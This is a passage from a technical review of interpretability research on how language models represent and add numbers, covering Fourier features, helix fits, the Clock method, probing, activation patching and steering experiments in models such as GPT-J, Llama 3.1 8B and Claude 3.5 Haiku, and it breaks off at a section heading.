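In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the periods 2, 5 and 10. They used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the token embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 vary at each period. They found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including transformers (GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3), language models of other designs (Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear) and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText.

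Fu and colleagues found the same spikes without using a model, by counting how often each number occurs in the training text and applying the Fourier transform to the counts. A likely reason is that people write round numbers such as 20, 25 and 30 more often than their neighbours, so the counts rise and fall with periods of 5 and 10. If one direction in an embedding tracks how common a number is, the embedding will have the spikes too. But that direction doesn't identify the last digit, since 27 and 28 can be about equally common.

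They therefore also tested whether a linear probe can read the remainder when n is divided by T (the last digit, for T = 10) from the embedding. Their Theorem 1 relates this test to Φ_T, the total power at period T and its fractions T/2, T/3 and so on. If N numbers fall into T classes by remainder, Φ_T/N equals the variance among the classes' average vectors.

According to the first part of the theorem, no linear probe can beat chance if Φ_T is zero, meaning that all the averages coincide. This is true of logistic regression, the probe Fu and colleagues used, but not of every linear classifier. For example, the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 could lie at −2, 1 and 1 on a line, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 at 2, −1 and −1. Both averages are then zero, but a threshold at zero classifies four of the six numbers correctly.

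The second part states that Φ_T can be as large as one likes while linear classifiers stay arbitrarily close to chance. The proof writes n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete multiples of T. It then gives each number a single coordinate,

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

For T = 10, the number 27 has r = 7 and m = 2. Every class contains the same values of m, so the differences between class averages depend on A but not on B, and Φ_T = A²N(T² − 1)/12. With A = 1 and N = 1,000, Φ_T is 8,250 for every B. The table compares three values of B.

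| B | e(27) | e(36) | e(37) | Power at period 10, compared with nearby periods | Best linear accuracy for the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.002 | 6.003 | 7.003 | 100 million times higher | 100% |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 100 times higher | At most 10.9% |
| 10 | 27 | 36 | 37 | The same | At most 10.9% |

With B = 0.001, the numbers cluster by last digit. With B = 1, up to ten numbers share a position, all with different last digits. For example, 9, 18, 27 and so on up to 90 are all at position 9. A classifier must give the same answer for every number at a position, so it can get only one of them right. There are only 109 positions, so it can get at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers right. With B = 10, the embedding is the ordinary number line. A linear classifier can cut it into at most ten stretches, and each contains every last digit about equally often.

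The published proof requires B > (T − 1)A. For T = 10, this limits the power at period 10 to 1.23 times the level at nearby periods, so the proof establishes a large total power but barely a visible spike. The row with B = 1 is outside that range and shows that the conclusion also holds when the spike is clear.

A real embedding has hundreds of directions, so a probe succeeds if the classes differ along some direction in which numbers of the same class vary little. Fu and colleagues correctly conclude that a spectrum alone can't show whether such a direction exists, because it adds up power over all directions. They criticize earlier work, including that of Nanda and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from spectra. This criticism is weaker for Nanda and colleagues, who also removed individual frequencies and measured how much worse the model performed. It matters more for Štefánik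 and colleagues' finding that eight models share their strongest frequencies, which may simply reflect the frequencies of numbers in text.

### Training one model on altered text

To find out what makes remainders separable, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They used Llama 3's tokenizer and scored the probes on held-out numbers with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

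κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

A κ of 0 is chance and 100 per cent is perfect. The transformer reached 96 per cent at period 2 and 85 per cent at period 10. The period 10 score corresponds to reading the last digit correctly about 87 per cent of the time. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that reads text in order and keeps a fixed-size memory, reached 95 and 78 per cent. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance, as did the raw number frequencies. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about 100 times smaller.

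The transformer's κ was only 63.5 at period 5, although a number's last digit determines its remainder when divided by 5. A circle of period 10 puts 2 and 7 on opposite sides, while a probe for period 5 must group them together. The lower score suggests that the period-5 part of the embedding is weaker, not that the information is missing.

Fu and colleagues then trained the transformer again under four kinds of change:

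- They limited how many number tokens could influence one another. They cut each text into segments with at most eight, two or one of them, and the model could not look beyond a segment.
- They shortened the context from 1,024 tokens to 64, 8, 4 or 2. With two tokens, the model predicts each word from the previous one alone.
- They swapped numbers between documents. Each text received a run of numbers from elsewhere in the original order, so numbers kept realistic sequences but lost their connection to the surrounding words.
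- They replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs. This preserved the frequencies and destroyed everything else.

| Training condition | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| Up to 8 numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Up to 2 numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| 1 number per segment | 45.0 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
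| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers replaced at random | Chance |

The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, even random replacement, so number frequencies are enough to produce them. Separable remainders, however, require information about which words and numbers appear together.

Surrounding words seem to be an important source of that information. With one number per segment, the model can't learn from numbers that appear together, yet κ is still 45 at period 10 and 86 at period 2. Even one neighbouring token helps. For example, the suffix in 21st or 27th depends on the last digit, though Fu and colleagues didn't test which phrases matter. The effect of other numbers is harder to isolate because cutting texts between numbers also removes surrounding words, so some of the drop in κ from 85 to 45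 at period 10 may come from the shorter context.

### Architecture and optimizer

The choice of optimizer, the rule that updates a network's weights during training, moderately affected the scores but hardly changed the spectra. Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, a standard choice, with the newer Muon. At period 10, Muon did better for the transformer (85.4 against 72.1) and Gated DeltaNet (77.8 against 69.7), while AdamW did better for Mamba-2, another recurrent design (80.1 against 76.7).

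Architecture mattered more. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference, but giving it a residual stream like a transformer's raised κ from chance to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10. Recurrence therefore did not cause the LSTM's failure, and the two successful recurrent designs also support this conclusion. Word2vec and a related count-based method, both trained on the same text, reached only 29.3 and 27.1 at period 10.

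Released models score much higher than the 300-million-parameter ones. In eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, κ was at least 98 at periods 2, 5 and 10. Some larger models also separate remainders unrelated to decimal notation. Llama 3 8B reached 99.8 at period 3 but stayed at chance at period 7, where DeepSeek-V3 reached 84.4. A helix with only the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 therefore leaves out some of the structure in these models' embeddings.

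### Training on addition alone

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch only on addition, using both optimizers and two random starting points for each. When the numbers had up to nine digits, and therefore up to three tokens, every run produced sharp spectral spikes and near-perfect probe accuracy at periods 2, 5 and 10. When every number and every sum fit in one token, the spectra differed between runs and probe accuracy stayed near chance.

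Their explanation is that splitting numbers into tokens turns ordinary addition into modular addition. In 27,600 + 5,700 = 33,300, the last token of the answer is 300, the remainder of 600 + 700 on division by 1,000. The token to its left is 27 + 5 plus the carry. The model therefore has to add modulo 1,000 at every position, much like the small networks trained only on modular addition. These models use the same vectors for inputs and outputs, so training them to produce the right remainder directly shapes the embeddings. A sum that fits in one token never wraps around, so training doesn't favour one period over another.

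The comparison is confounded because there are only about 500,000 single-token sums, and the models saw each about a thousand times, which encourages memorization. With AdamW, only one of the two runs generalized to unseen sums. A better comparison kept the task at six-digit addition and changed only the tokenizer. Remainders were separable with three-digit tokens but not with tokens of up to six digits. But a vocabulary of six-digit tokens is about a thousand times larger, so the model sees each number far less often.

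Probes were also near chance on the run that generalized on single-token sums, so the model apparently learned to add without separable remainders in its embeddings.

The number base also affected the periods. After training on six-digit sums in base 10, probes were perfect at periods 2, 5 and 10. With base 15, they were perfect at 3, 5 and 15. With base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes performed at chance. Fu and colleagues point out that addition modulo 10 splits into separate additions modulo 2 and modulo 5, while 16 isn't the product of two smaller numbers with no common factor. This can't be the whole explanation, because Nanda and colleagues' network learned circles for addition modulo 113, which doesn't split either because 113 is prime.

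### How far the experiments support the theory

The pretraining results support the general claim that co-occurrence shapes how a model arranges numbers. Destroying co-occurrence reduced probe performance to chance. When numbers never shared a segment, words alone could still supply much of the structure, much as Karkada and colleagues recovered the circle of months from seasonal words.

Their more specific assumption, that co-occurrence depends only on the difference between two values, remains untested for numbers. Fu and colleagues didn't measure how often two numbers appear together as a function of their difference. The spikes can't establish whether the assumption holds, because frequencies alone produce them.

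Karkada and colleagues suggest that the geometry of representations depends largely on the data and not on the architecture or the task. The spikes fit this claim, but the separable remainders do not, because models trained on the same text had very different κ values at period 10: 85 for a transformer, 29 for word2vec and about 0 for an LSTM.

The addition experiments suggest that a task can also produce a periodic arrangement, since their models saw no ordinary text. This is consistent with Modell and colleagues' proposal that curves bend in ways that make later computations easier. For models trained on text, the evidence that the arrangement helps with arithmetic is weaker. When Fu and colleagues trained two of their text models further on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the one pretrained on the original text learned much faster than the one pretrained on random numbers. But the second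 model also couldn't learn anything else about numbers from its text, including their size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separable remainders.

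## Interventions on addition in pretrained models

A model can learn periodic number representations from its training text or its training tasks, but it might not use them to add. To test whether it does, researchers change the representations and check whether the answers change as predicted.

### Filtering out slow and fast waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260, such as "Put together 15 and 93". The fine-tuned model answered 99.74 per cent of held-out sums correctly.

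Applying the model's output weights to what each layer adds to the residual stream gives every candidate answer a score. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of all numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2. The feed-forward part of layer 33, for example, favoured even numbers. Predictions from layers 20 to 30 were often within 10 of the correct answer but seldom exact. The scores can be broken down into waves across the candidate numbers, and the strongest of the short-period waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. On whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every five steps, so it also reflects the remainder on division by 5.

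Zhou and colleagues then filtered out either the slow waves (periods above 10.4) or the fast ones. Accuracy did not fall when they removed the slow waves from the attention outputs or the fast waves from the feed-forward outputs. They concluded that the feed-forward layers mainly supply the rough size of the answer and the attention layers mainly supply its remainders. Because each filter removes a whole band of waves, this result can't show which individual periods matter.

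Pretraining also mattered. The same network, trained on the sums from random initial weights, showed no sign of Fourier features and was less accurate. With token embeddings from a pretrained model, it reached perfect test accuracy.

### Patching a fitted helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested pretrained models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, without training them further on addition. GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. They focused their detailed analysis on GPT-J because its feed-forward layers have a simpler design than Llama's.

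"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" bases the helix's periods partly on data and partly on assumption. A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for 360 numbers had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The peak at 2 disappeared with 361 numbers, but this doesn't show the feature is absent, because a transform of an odd number of points contains no wave of exactly period 2. The paper also includes period 100 because it was strong and because people write numbers in base 10.

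At each layer, they fitted the helix to the activations at the first number in the sum. That number comes before the second one in the prompt, so its activation can't depend on the second. Each layer therefore has only 100 different activations at that position, one for each value of the first number, and reducing them to 100 dimensions before fitting loses no information.

To test the fit, they patched the helix's prediction for one number, such as 27, into a prompt with a different first number. They averaged the rise in the score of the matching answer over 100 pairs of prompts and compared the helix with four alternatives:

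- the model's actual activation for 27, which shows how large the effect can be;
- the first nine principal components of that activation;
- the four circles without the straight coordinate;
- a polynomial with nine terms.

The table covers addition and five other tasks. It gives the largest rise that each fit produced at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest rise from the actual activation. Values above 100 mean the fit had a larger effect than the actual activation.

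| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix does better than PCA and more than twice as well as the polynomial. The polynomial has as many terms as the helix and also depends smoothly on the number, so the helix's advantage over it must come from the helix's periodic terms. The circles alone, without the straight coordinate, do almost as well as the full helix, probably because the circle of period 100 already gives each number from 0 to 99 its own point.

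Kantamneni and Tegmark also deleted the helix's directions from the activation, which hurt the model's performance on addition about as much as deleting the whole activation. This ablation shows that addition depends on something in those directions, but the patching results are better evidence for the helical shape itself.

They also checked whether the curve continues smoothly between the numbers used to fit it. They fitted a helix of period 100 to all the numbers except those ending in 3, then projected the omitted numbers onto it. Each landed roughly where the fit predicted. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95.

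The helix doesn't capture everything GPT-J represents about a number. It does worse than PCA on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The last task only requires the model to repeat a, yet the helix recovers just 68 per cent of the effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the helix for addition and may use additional structure for other tasks.

### Working out 27 + 38 by angles

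Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the Clock, the method that Nanda and colleagues found in a small network. On each circle, the model would use the angle-addition identity to add the two numbers' angles. The table shows the result for 27 + 38.

| Coordinate | 27 | 38 | Sum | What the sum gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| Period 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
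| Period 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | Its last digit is 5 |
| Period 100 | 97.2° | 136.8° | 234° | Its last two digits are 65 |
| Straight | 27 | 38 | 65 | It is about 65 |

At period 10, the angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. Each digit takes up 36 degrees, so 180 degrees represents a last digit of 5. At period 100, each number takes up 3.6 degrees, so 234 degrees represents 65.

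An error of 10 degrees on the circle of period 100 moves the answer by almost three, so any number from 62 to 68 could be correct. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, 5, and 65 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

All four circles place 165 at the same point as 65, and sums in this data set go up to 198, so the model must use something else to tell the two numbers apart. It could use the straight coordinate or a wave with a longer period. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many neurons raise and lower the scores of candidate answers with a period of 200, which would separate 65 from 165.

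They also tested whether GPT-J could add with the straight coordinate alone. They fitted a line to the number activations after the first layer and added positions along it. The line explained 99.7 per cent of the variance, but for answers up to 100, adding this way was right less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself scored above 80 per cent on the same sums. The method often failed because the unexplained 0.3 per cent of the variance among the numbers 0 to 99 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, and an error of more than 0.5 is enough to change the answer. The result makes it unlikely that GPT-J simply adds along a line, though Kantamneni and Tegmark call it preliminary.

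### How GPT-J divides the work

GPT-J predicts the answer at the equals sign, the last token, so it has to bring both numbers there. It has 28 attention layers with 16 heads each, and each head gathers information from other tokens independently. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that patching 20 of the 448 heads had 83.9 per cent of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. Five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, use the helix for the sum to raise the answer's score. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both.

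The feed-forward layers have a larger effect, and eleven of them account for 95 per cent of it. In layers 14 to 18, the helix for a + b fits their outputs better and better, which mostly affect the answer through later layers. From layer 19, the fit gets worse and more of the output affects the answer scores directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore propose that layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

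At some layers, patching in the nine-term helix fit for a + b reproduces the effect of the last token's activation better than patching in a fit with 27 principal components. This is stronger evidence that the model combines the two numbers than a successful linear probe for the sum, because such a probe could add linear coordinates for a and b itself. A linear probe can't compute cos(w(a+b)) from the separate waves for a and b, because that requires multiplying their coordinates. If the wave for the sum is present, some part of the model has therefore probably combined the numbers.

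The same pattern appears in individual neurons. GPT-J still completed 80 per cent of prompts correctly with only 4,587 neurons active, about 1 per cent of the total, and the rest fixed at their averages. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled each neuron's input as a combination of linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b, with wave periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each neuron's model has 27 fitted values and covers 10,000 sums. Replacing the real inputs with the modelled ones preserved about 75 per cent of the performance.

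### The missing multiplication step

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. They suggest that the feed-forward layers use the angle-addition identity, but did not find the multiplication it requires inside the model. The Pizza, the other method found in small networks, also starts with circles for the two numbers and ends with the right angle for the sum. There is therefore good evidence that GPT-J adds with periodic representations, but it doesn't show that GPT-J uses the Clock.

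The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B. The helix works well for its input numbers, but patching the helix for a + b at the last token has less effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method, perhaps because its feed-forward layers have a different design. They also note that a model such as Gemma 2 9B, which splits every number into single digits, needs further steps to combine them.

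### Narrow rules and lookup tables

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a different account of addition in some of the same models. They argue that a model answers arithmetic questions with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of neurons that each apply a narrow rule. One neuron might fire when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the correct answer gets the highest score because it fits many of the rules.

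A neuron can follow such a rule and still be part of a helix. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(36° × (n − 5)), where n is the sum, and the neuron fires when this exceeds 0.9. The cosine is 1 when the sum ends in 5 but only 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, so the neuron fires only for sums that end in 5. Nikankin and colleagues could describe this as a rule about remainders, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe the same computation as a wave of period 10. Similarly, a neuron with the same threshold whose input is a wave of period 100 that peaks at 65 would fire for sums from 58 to 72, which is a rule about size, although it would also fire from 158 to 172.

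The accounts differ over whether the model first builds a representation of the sum. If each rule went directly from patterns in a and b to a set of answers, the model would not need a helix for a + b, but the patching results at the last token suggest that GPT-J does build one. The accounts also differ over neurons that respond to non-periodic patterns, such as two identical inputs. The helix formula doesn't describe these neurons well. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the neurons they saw in GPT-J differ from some that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. Llama may therefore combine a helix with other rules.

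In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. They approximated the model's feed-forward layers with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and traced how these features affect one another. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One produced a rough estimate of the answer, near 92. The other combined the last digits, 6 and 9, to give an answer ending in 5. Together, the paths gave 95.

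This division is compatible with the helix, since a straight coordinate and long periods can give the rough size while periods 2, 5 and 10 give the last digit. It also resembles the one Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. But Lindsey and colleagues describe the last-digit step as a lookup table, in which a feature for the last digits 6 and 9 leads to an answer ending in 5. The Clock uses one formula for every pair of digits, so the two accounts differ on how the model computes the last digit.

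The lookup table could also be an artifact of the method. An approximation that allows only a few active features has to divide a smooth wave into separate pieces, and those pieces might look like table entries. Moving an input halfway between two digits on the circle of period 10 could help distinguish a lookup table from the Clock. If the model uses the Clock, the sum's angle should also be halfway between two digits, while a lookup table would tend to give one digit or the other.

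### Six months after August

The evidence for the Clock was weakest for Llama 3.1 8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how this model adds numbers and how it answers questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?"

Feucht and colleagues found that to work out which month is six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same base-10 circles as for ordinary sums, and only later converts 14 into February. It does this instead of adding angles on the circle of months that Engels and colleagues found. On that circle each month takes up 30 degrees, so adding six months (180 degrees) to August (240 degrees) would give 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or February.

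| Circle | Six | August (8) | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 12 | 180° | 240° | 60° | 2, so February |
| Period 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | Last digit 4 |
| Period 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14 |

The model's accuracy fits the second method. It answered every question about months correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent of them when the sum was greater than 12. If the model worked by moving around a circle of months, passing December should not make it less accurate. Llama also did poorly on most questions that asked directly for a sum modulo some number, including modulo 7, 12 and 24.

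### Searching for the subspace

Feucht and colleagues looked for the directions that hold each part of the question. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular directions in the residual stream. It then replaces the part of one prompt's activation that lies along those directions with the same part from another prompt:

new activation = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁).

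Here h₁ comes from the prompt the model is answering and h₂ from the other prompt. Training adjusts R until the swap changes the answer as intended, while the model's weights stay fixed. For example, transferring only the starting month from "six months after October" to "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the intended answer. The table gives results at the last token, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18 for the two inputs and just after it for the answer.

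| Task | Starting value, before | Amount added, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The subspaces have 8 to 16 dimensions out of 4,096. After the feed-forward step, accuracy for the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the model combines the inputs in that step. For ordinary addition, the two numbers are harder to separate even before this step, so the model may already have begun to combine them.

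Scores are high partly because training selects directions for which the swap works. Feucht and colleagues tested each subspace on 512 pairs of prompts not used in training, which guards against memorization. But a good score doesn't show what the directions represent. Swaps between different tasks give better evidence of that, because training didn't include those combinations.

### Patching between tasks

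If Llama computes 14 for "six months after August", the activation should contain much the same information as it does for "6 + 8 =". Feucht and colleagues tested this by joining the answer subspaces from the two tasks and swapping activations between them.

They first transferred activations from ordinary sums to questions about months, weekdays and hours. Transferring the activation for 6 + 8 to any question about months should produce February. At layer 18, these transfers gave the intended answer at least 40 per cent of the time in each task. For months, the transfers succeeded about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

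They also transferred activations in the other direction, from questions about months to ordinary sums. The model then output either the expected number or one exactly 100 too high in more than 60 per cent of cases. For example, the activation for "six months after August" raised the scores of both 14 and 114. The transferred activation probably doesn't specify the hundreds digit, because sums of months never reach 100.

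In these swaps, activations from questions with sums of 9 and 21 also produced 9 and 21 respectively, even though the answer to both questions is September. A circle of months would put both sums at the same point, so this is strong evidence that the model still represents the ordinary sum at layer 18.

The swaps even recovered correct sums from questions the model got wrong. For "twenty months after October", the model computes 30 but fails to convert 30 into June. On the month questions it answered incorrectly, the transferred activation gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases.

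Feucht and colleagues also searched directly for circles of months, weekdays and hours. They found circles at the token for the starting value throughout the model, but at the last token they could not reliably find circles for the answer until layers 22 to 25. They found none at layer 18, where the model combines the inputs. They searched only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a small circle. The swaps between tasks don't have this limitation and support the same conclusion.

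Weekdays were harder to interpret because they have no standard numbering. The swaps worked best when Monday counted as 5, but a later steering experiment worked best when Saturday counted as 0. The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and the week from Saturday to Friday runs from 10 to 16. The steering experiment for weekdays used only periods 2, 5 and 10, and at all three periods 10 to 16 are equivalent to 0 to 6.

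### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that write the sum. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. For ordinary addition, 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer, had vectors that lay largely within the answer subspace. Sixteen neurons met the same standard for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

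The researchers then switched off either the 28 neurons or all the others in the layer. The table gives the model's accuracy. For weekdays, months and hours, the amount added was limited to one cycle.

| Task | Normal | Only the 28 active | The 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Ordinary addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

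The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to addition, since switching off all the others has a fairly small effect. But accuracy stays well above chance without the 28, so other layers must be able to supply part of the answer. With only the 28 active, most of the additional errors in ordinary addition occur when both numbers are large. Feucht and colleagues suggest that they failed to select some neurons with long periods.

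The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group has its own circle, and each neuron in the group pushes the activation in a fixed direction in that circle's plane. The sum of these pushes points towards the answer. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum in the period-10 group points to 2, the last digit of 22.

These groups show how the rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe could produce a circle. One of the two period-2 neurons fires only when both inputs are even, and the other only when exactly one is even. Together, these narrow rules determine whether the sum is even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two neurons, the model assigned more probability to answers next to the correct one.

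Llama's design could also carry out the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. Each neuron in its feed-forward layers computes two values from the activation, the gate and the up value. It passes the gate through a smooth function and multiplies the result by the up value. If one value tracks a wave in a and the other tracks a wave in b, their product is roughly what the Clock requires.

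Some neurons fit this description in the questions about hours. In one neuron with period 5, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up value responds when the number of hours added leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. "Six hours after 15:00" satisfies both conditions. About 17 of the 28 neurons separate the inputs this way for hours, but none do for ordinary addition, where both values depend on both numbers. Neurons that mix the inputs can still produce the necessary products, because multiplying two sums multiplies each part of one by each part of the other. Feucht and colleagues did not show that these products follow the Clock's formula.

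### Steering at ten times the natural size

To test the circles themselves, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the sine and cosine of the sum in ordinary addition. The probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The researchers also found circles with base-10 periods when they applied the same probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours.

The researchers then used the probes to change the sum. For a target sum n′ and period T, they moved the activation so that the two probes returned

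α·r·cos(2πn′/T) and α·r·sin(2πn′/T),

where r is the circle's radius for that prompt and α is the steering strength. For "four months after March", with a sum of 7, steering to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over all the prompts, the edits moved the model's predictions to the intended month, hour, weekday or number. They were less reliable for individual prompts, and steering mostly failed on "three months after January".

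These results used an edit strength of 10. A strength of 1 would move the activation to a new angle on the circle, at its natural radius. A strength of 10 puts the activation nine radii away from the nearest point on the circle. The experiment therefore shows that the direction of the edit influences the answer, but it doesn't show that a point on the natural circle is enough to determine the answer.

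Feucht and colleagues suggest that the circles alone may not override what later layers compute. The model could have other information about the original sum that a small edit leaves in place. The probes may also point in slightly wrong directions, because a direction that predicts a value need not be the one later layers use. The second explanation seems likely to account for at least part of the result, because swapping the eight-dimensional answer subspace for months at its natural size worked 85 per cent of the time, while the steering for months changed ten directions and still needed the extra strength.

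The main text of Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work, presents the steering as proof that the model computes with these circles. A footnote adds that the edits enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, so the account is "compelling, but incomplete". That seems right, since the swaps and ablations are strong evidence for a shared way of adding, but the steering is weaker evidence that the circles are all it needs.

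The study covers one model and questions that move forwards in time. It does not explain how later layers turn 14 into February.

### Numbers bound to positions

In a longer expression, the model also has to keep track of where each number belongs. For example, 7 + 2 × 3 and 2 + 7 × 3 contain the same numbers but have different values. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) studied this in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using a method called DISCOVER.

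They describe each activation as a set of symbols bound to roles. In arithmetic, a symbol can be a number and its role is its position in the expression. If f is the vector for a symbol and r the vector for its role, the activation is approximately

W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b,

where W and b are the same for every expression at a given layer. The operation ⊗ multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r, so the same number produces a different result in each position. McCoy and colleagues learned all these quantities from GPT-OSS's activations on expressions with one multiplication and one addition, using integers from −9 to 9. When they replaced the model's own activations for the expression with the formula's output, at every layer, accuracy fell by only 2.36 percentage points.

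They also edited single symbols. In −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the formula's contribution for 3 and added the one for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language was 90.3 per cent.

These results are compatible with a helix but don't test for one. The method learns a separate vector for each number, and those vectors could form a helix or have no particular order. McCoy and colleagues also aimed only to describe how the model represents an expression, so their formula doesn't explain how the model multiplies or adds.

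## Interventions on comparison, counting and steering

Decimal addition depends on last digits, which repeat every ten numbers. Comparing two numbers requires only their order, while judging how far apart they are requires their exact positions. Two studies traced such tasks through a language model. One found that the model computes with a curve, and the other found that the model uses straight directions even though its activations contain a curve.

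### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Tokens aren't labeled with their length, so the model has to learn how many characters each one contains. It then has to add up the characters since the last line break and compare the total with the width of earlier lines. In the main example, lines hold 50 characters, the current line has reached 42 and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it, the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line.

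Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe explains 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count, which on its own would have suggested a straight line.

The curve ripples because six dimensions are too few to keep 150 counts fully apart. Ideally, each count would resemble its neighbours and be perpendicular to all the others, which takes many dimensions. On a ring of counts, the matrix of these ideal similarities is circulant, like the matrix for months in Karkada and colleagues' theory, so its eigenvectors are waves. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the strongest waves. If the ideal similarity has a very narrow peak, all the waves are about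 equally strong. Five dimensions then hold a constant and two pairs of waves, and two counts an angle θ apart have similarity

(1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ) / 5.

The similarity is 1 at θ = 0, reaches zero at 72 degrees, falls to −0.25 near 104 degrees and rises again to 0.2 on the opposite side of the ring. With seven dimensions, it first reaches zero at 51 degrees, so each added pair of dimensions separates neighbouring counts better. Haiku's count vectors show the same rebound. Waves explain at most 10 per cent less of the variance in these vectors than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible.

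Like the horseshoes in PCA plots, these ripples don't show that the model computes with the curve.

### Detecting the end of the line

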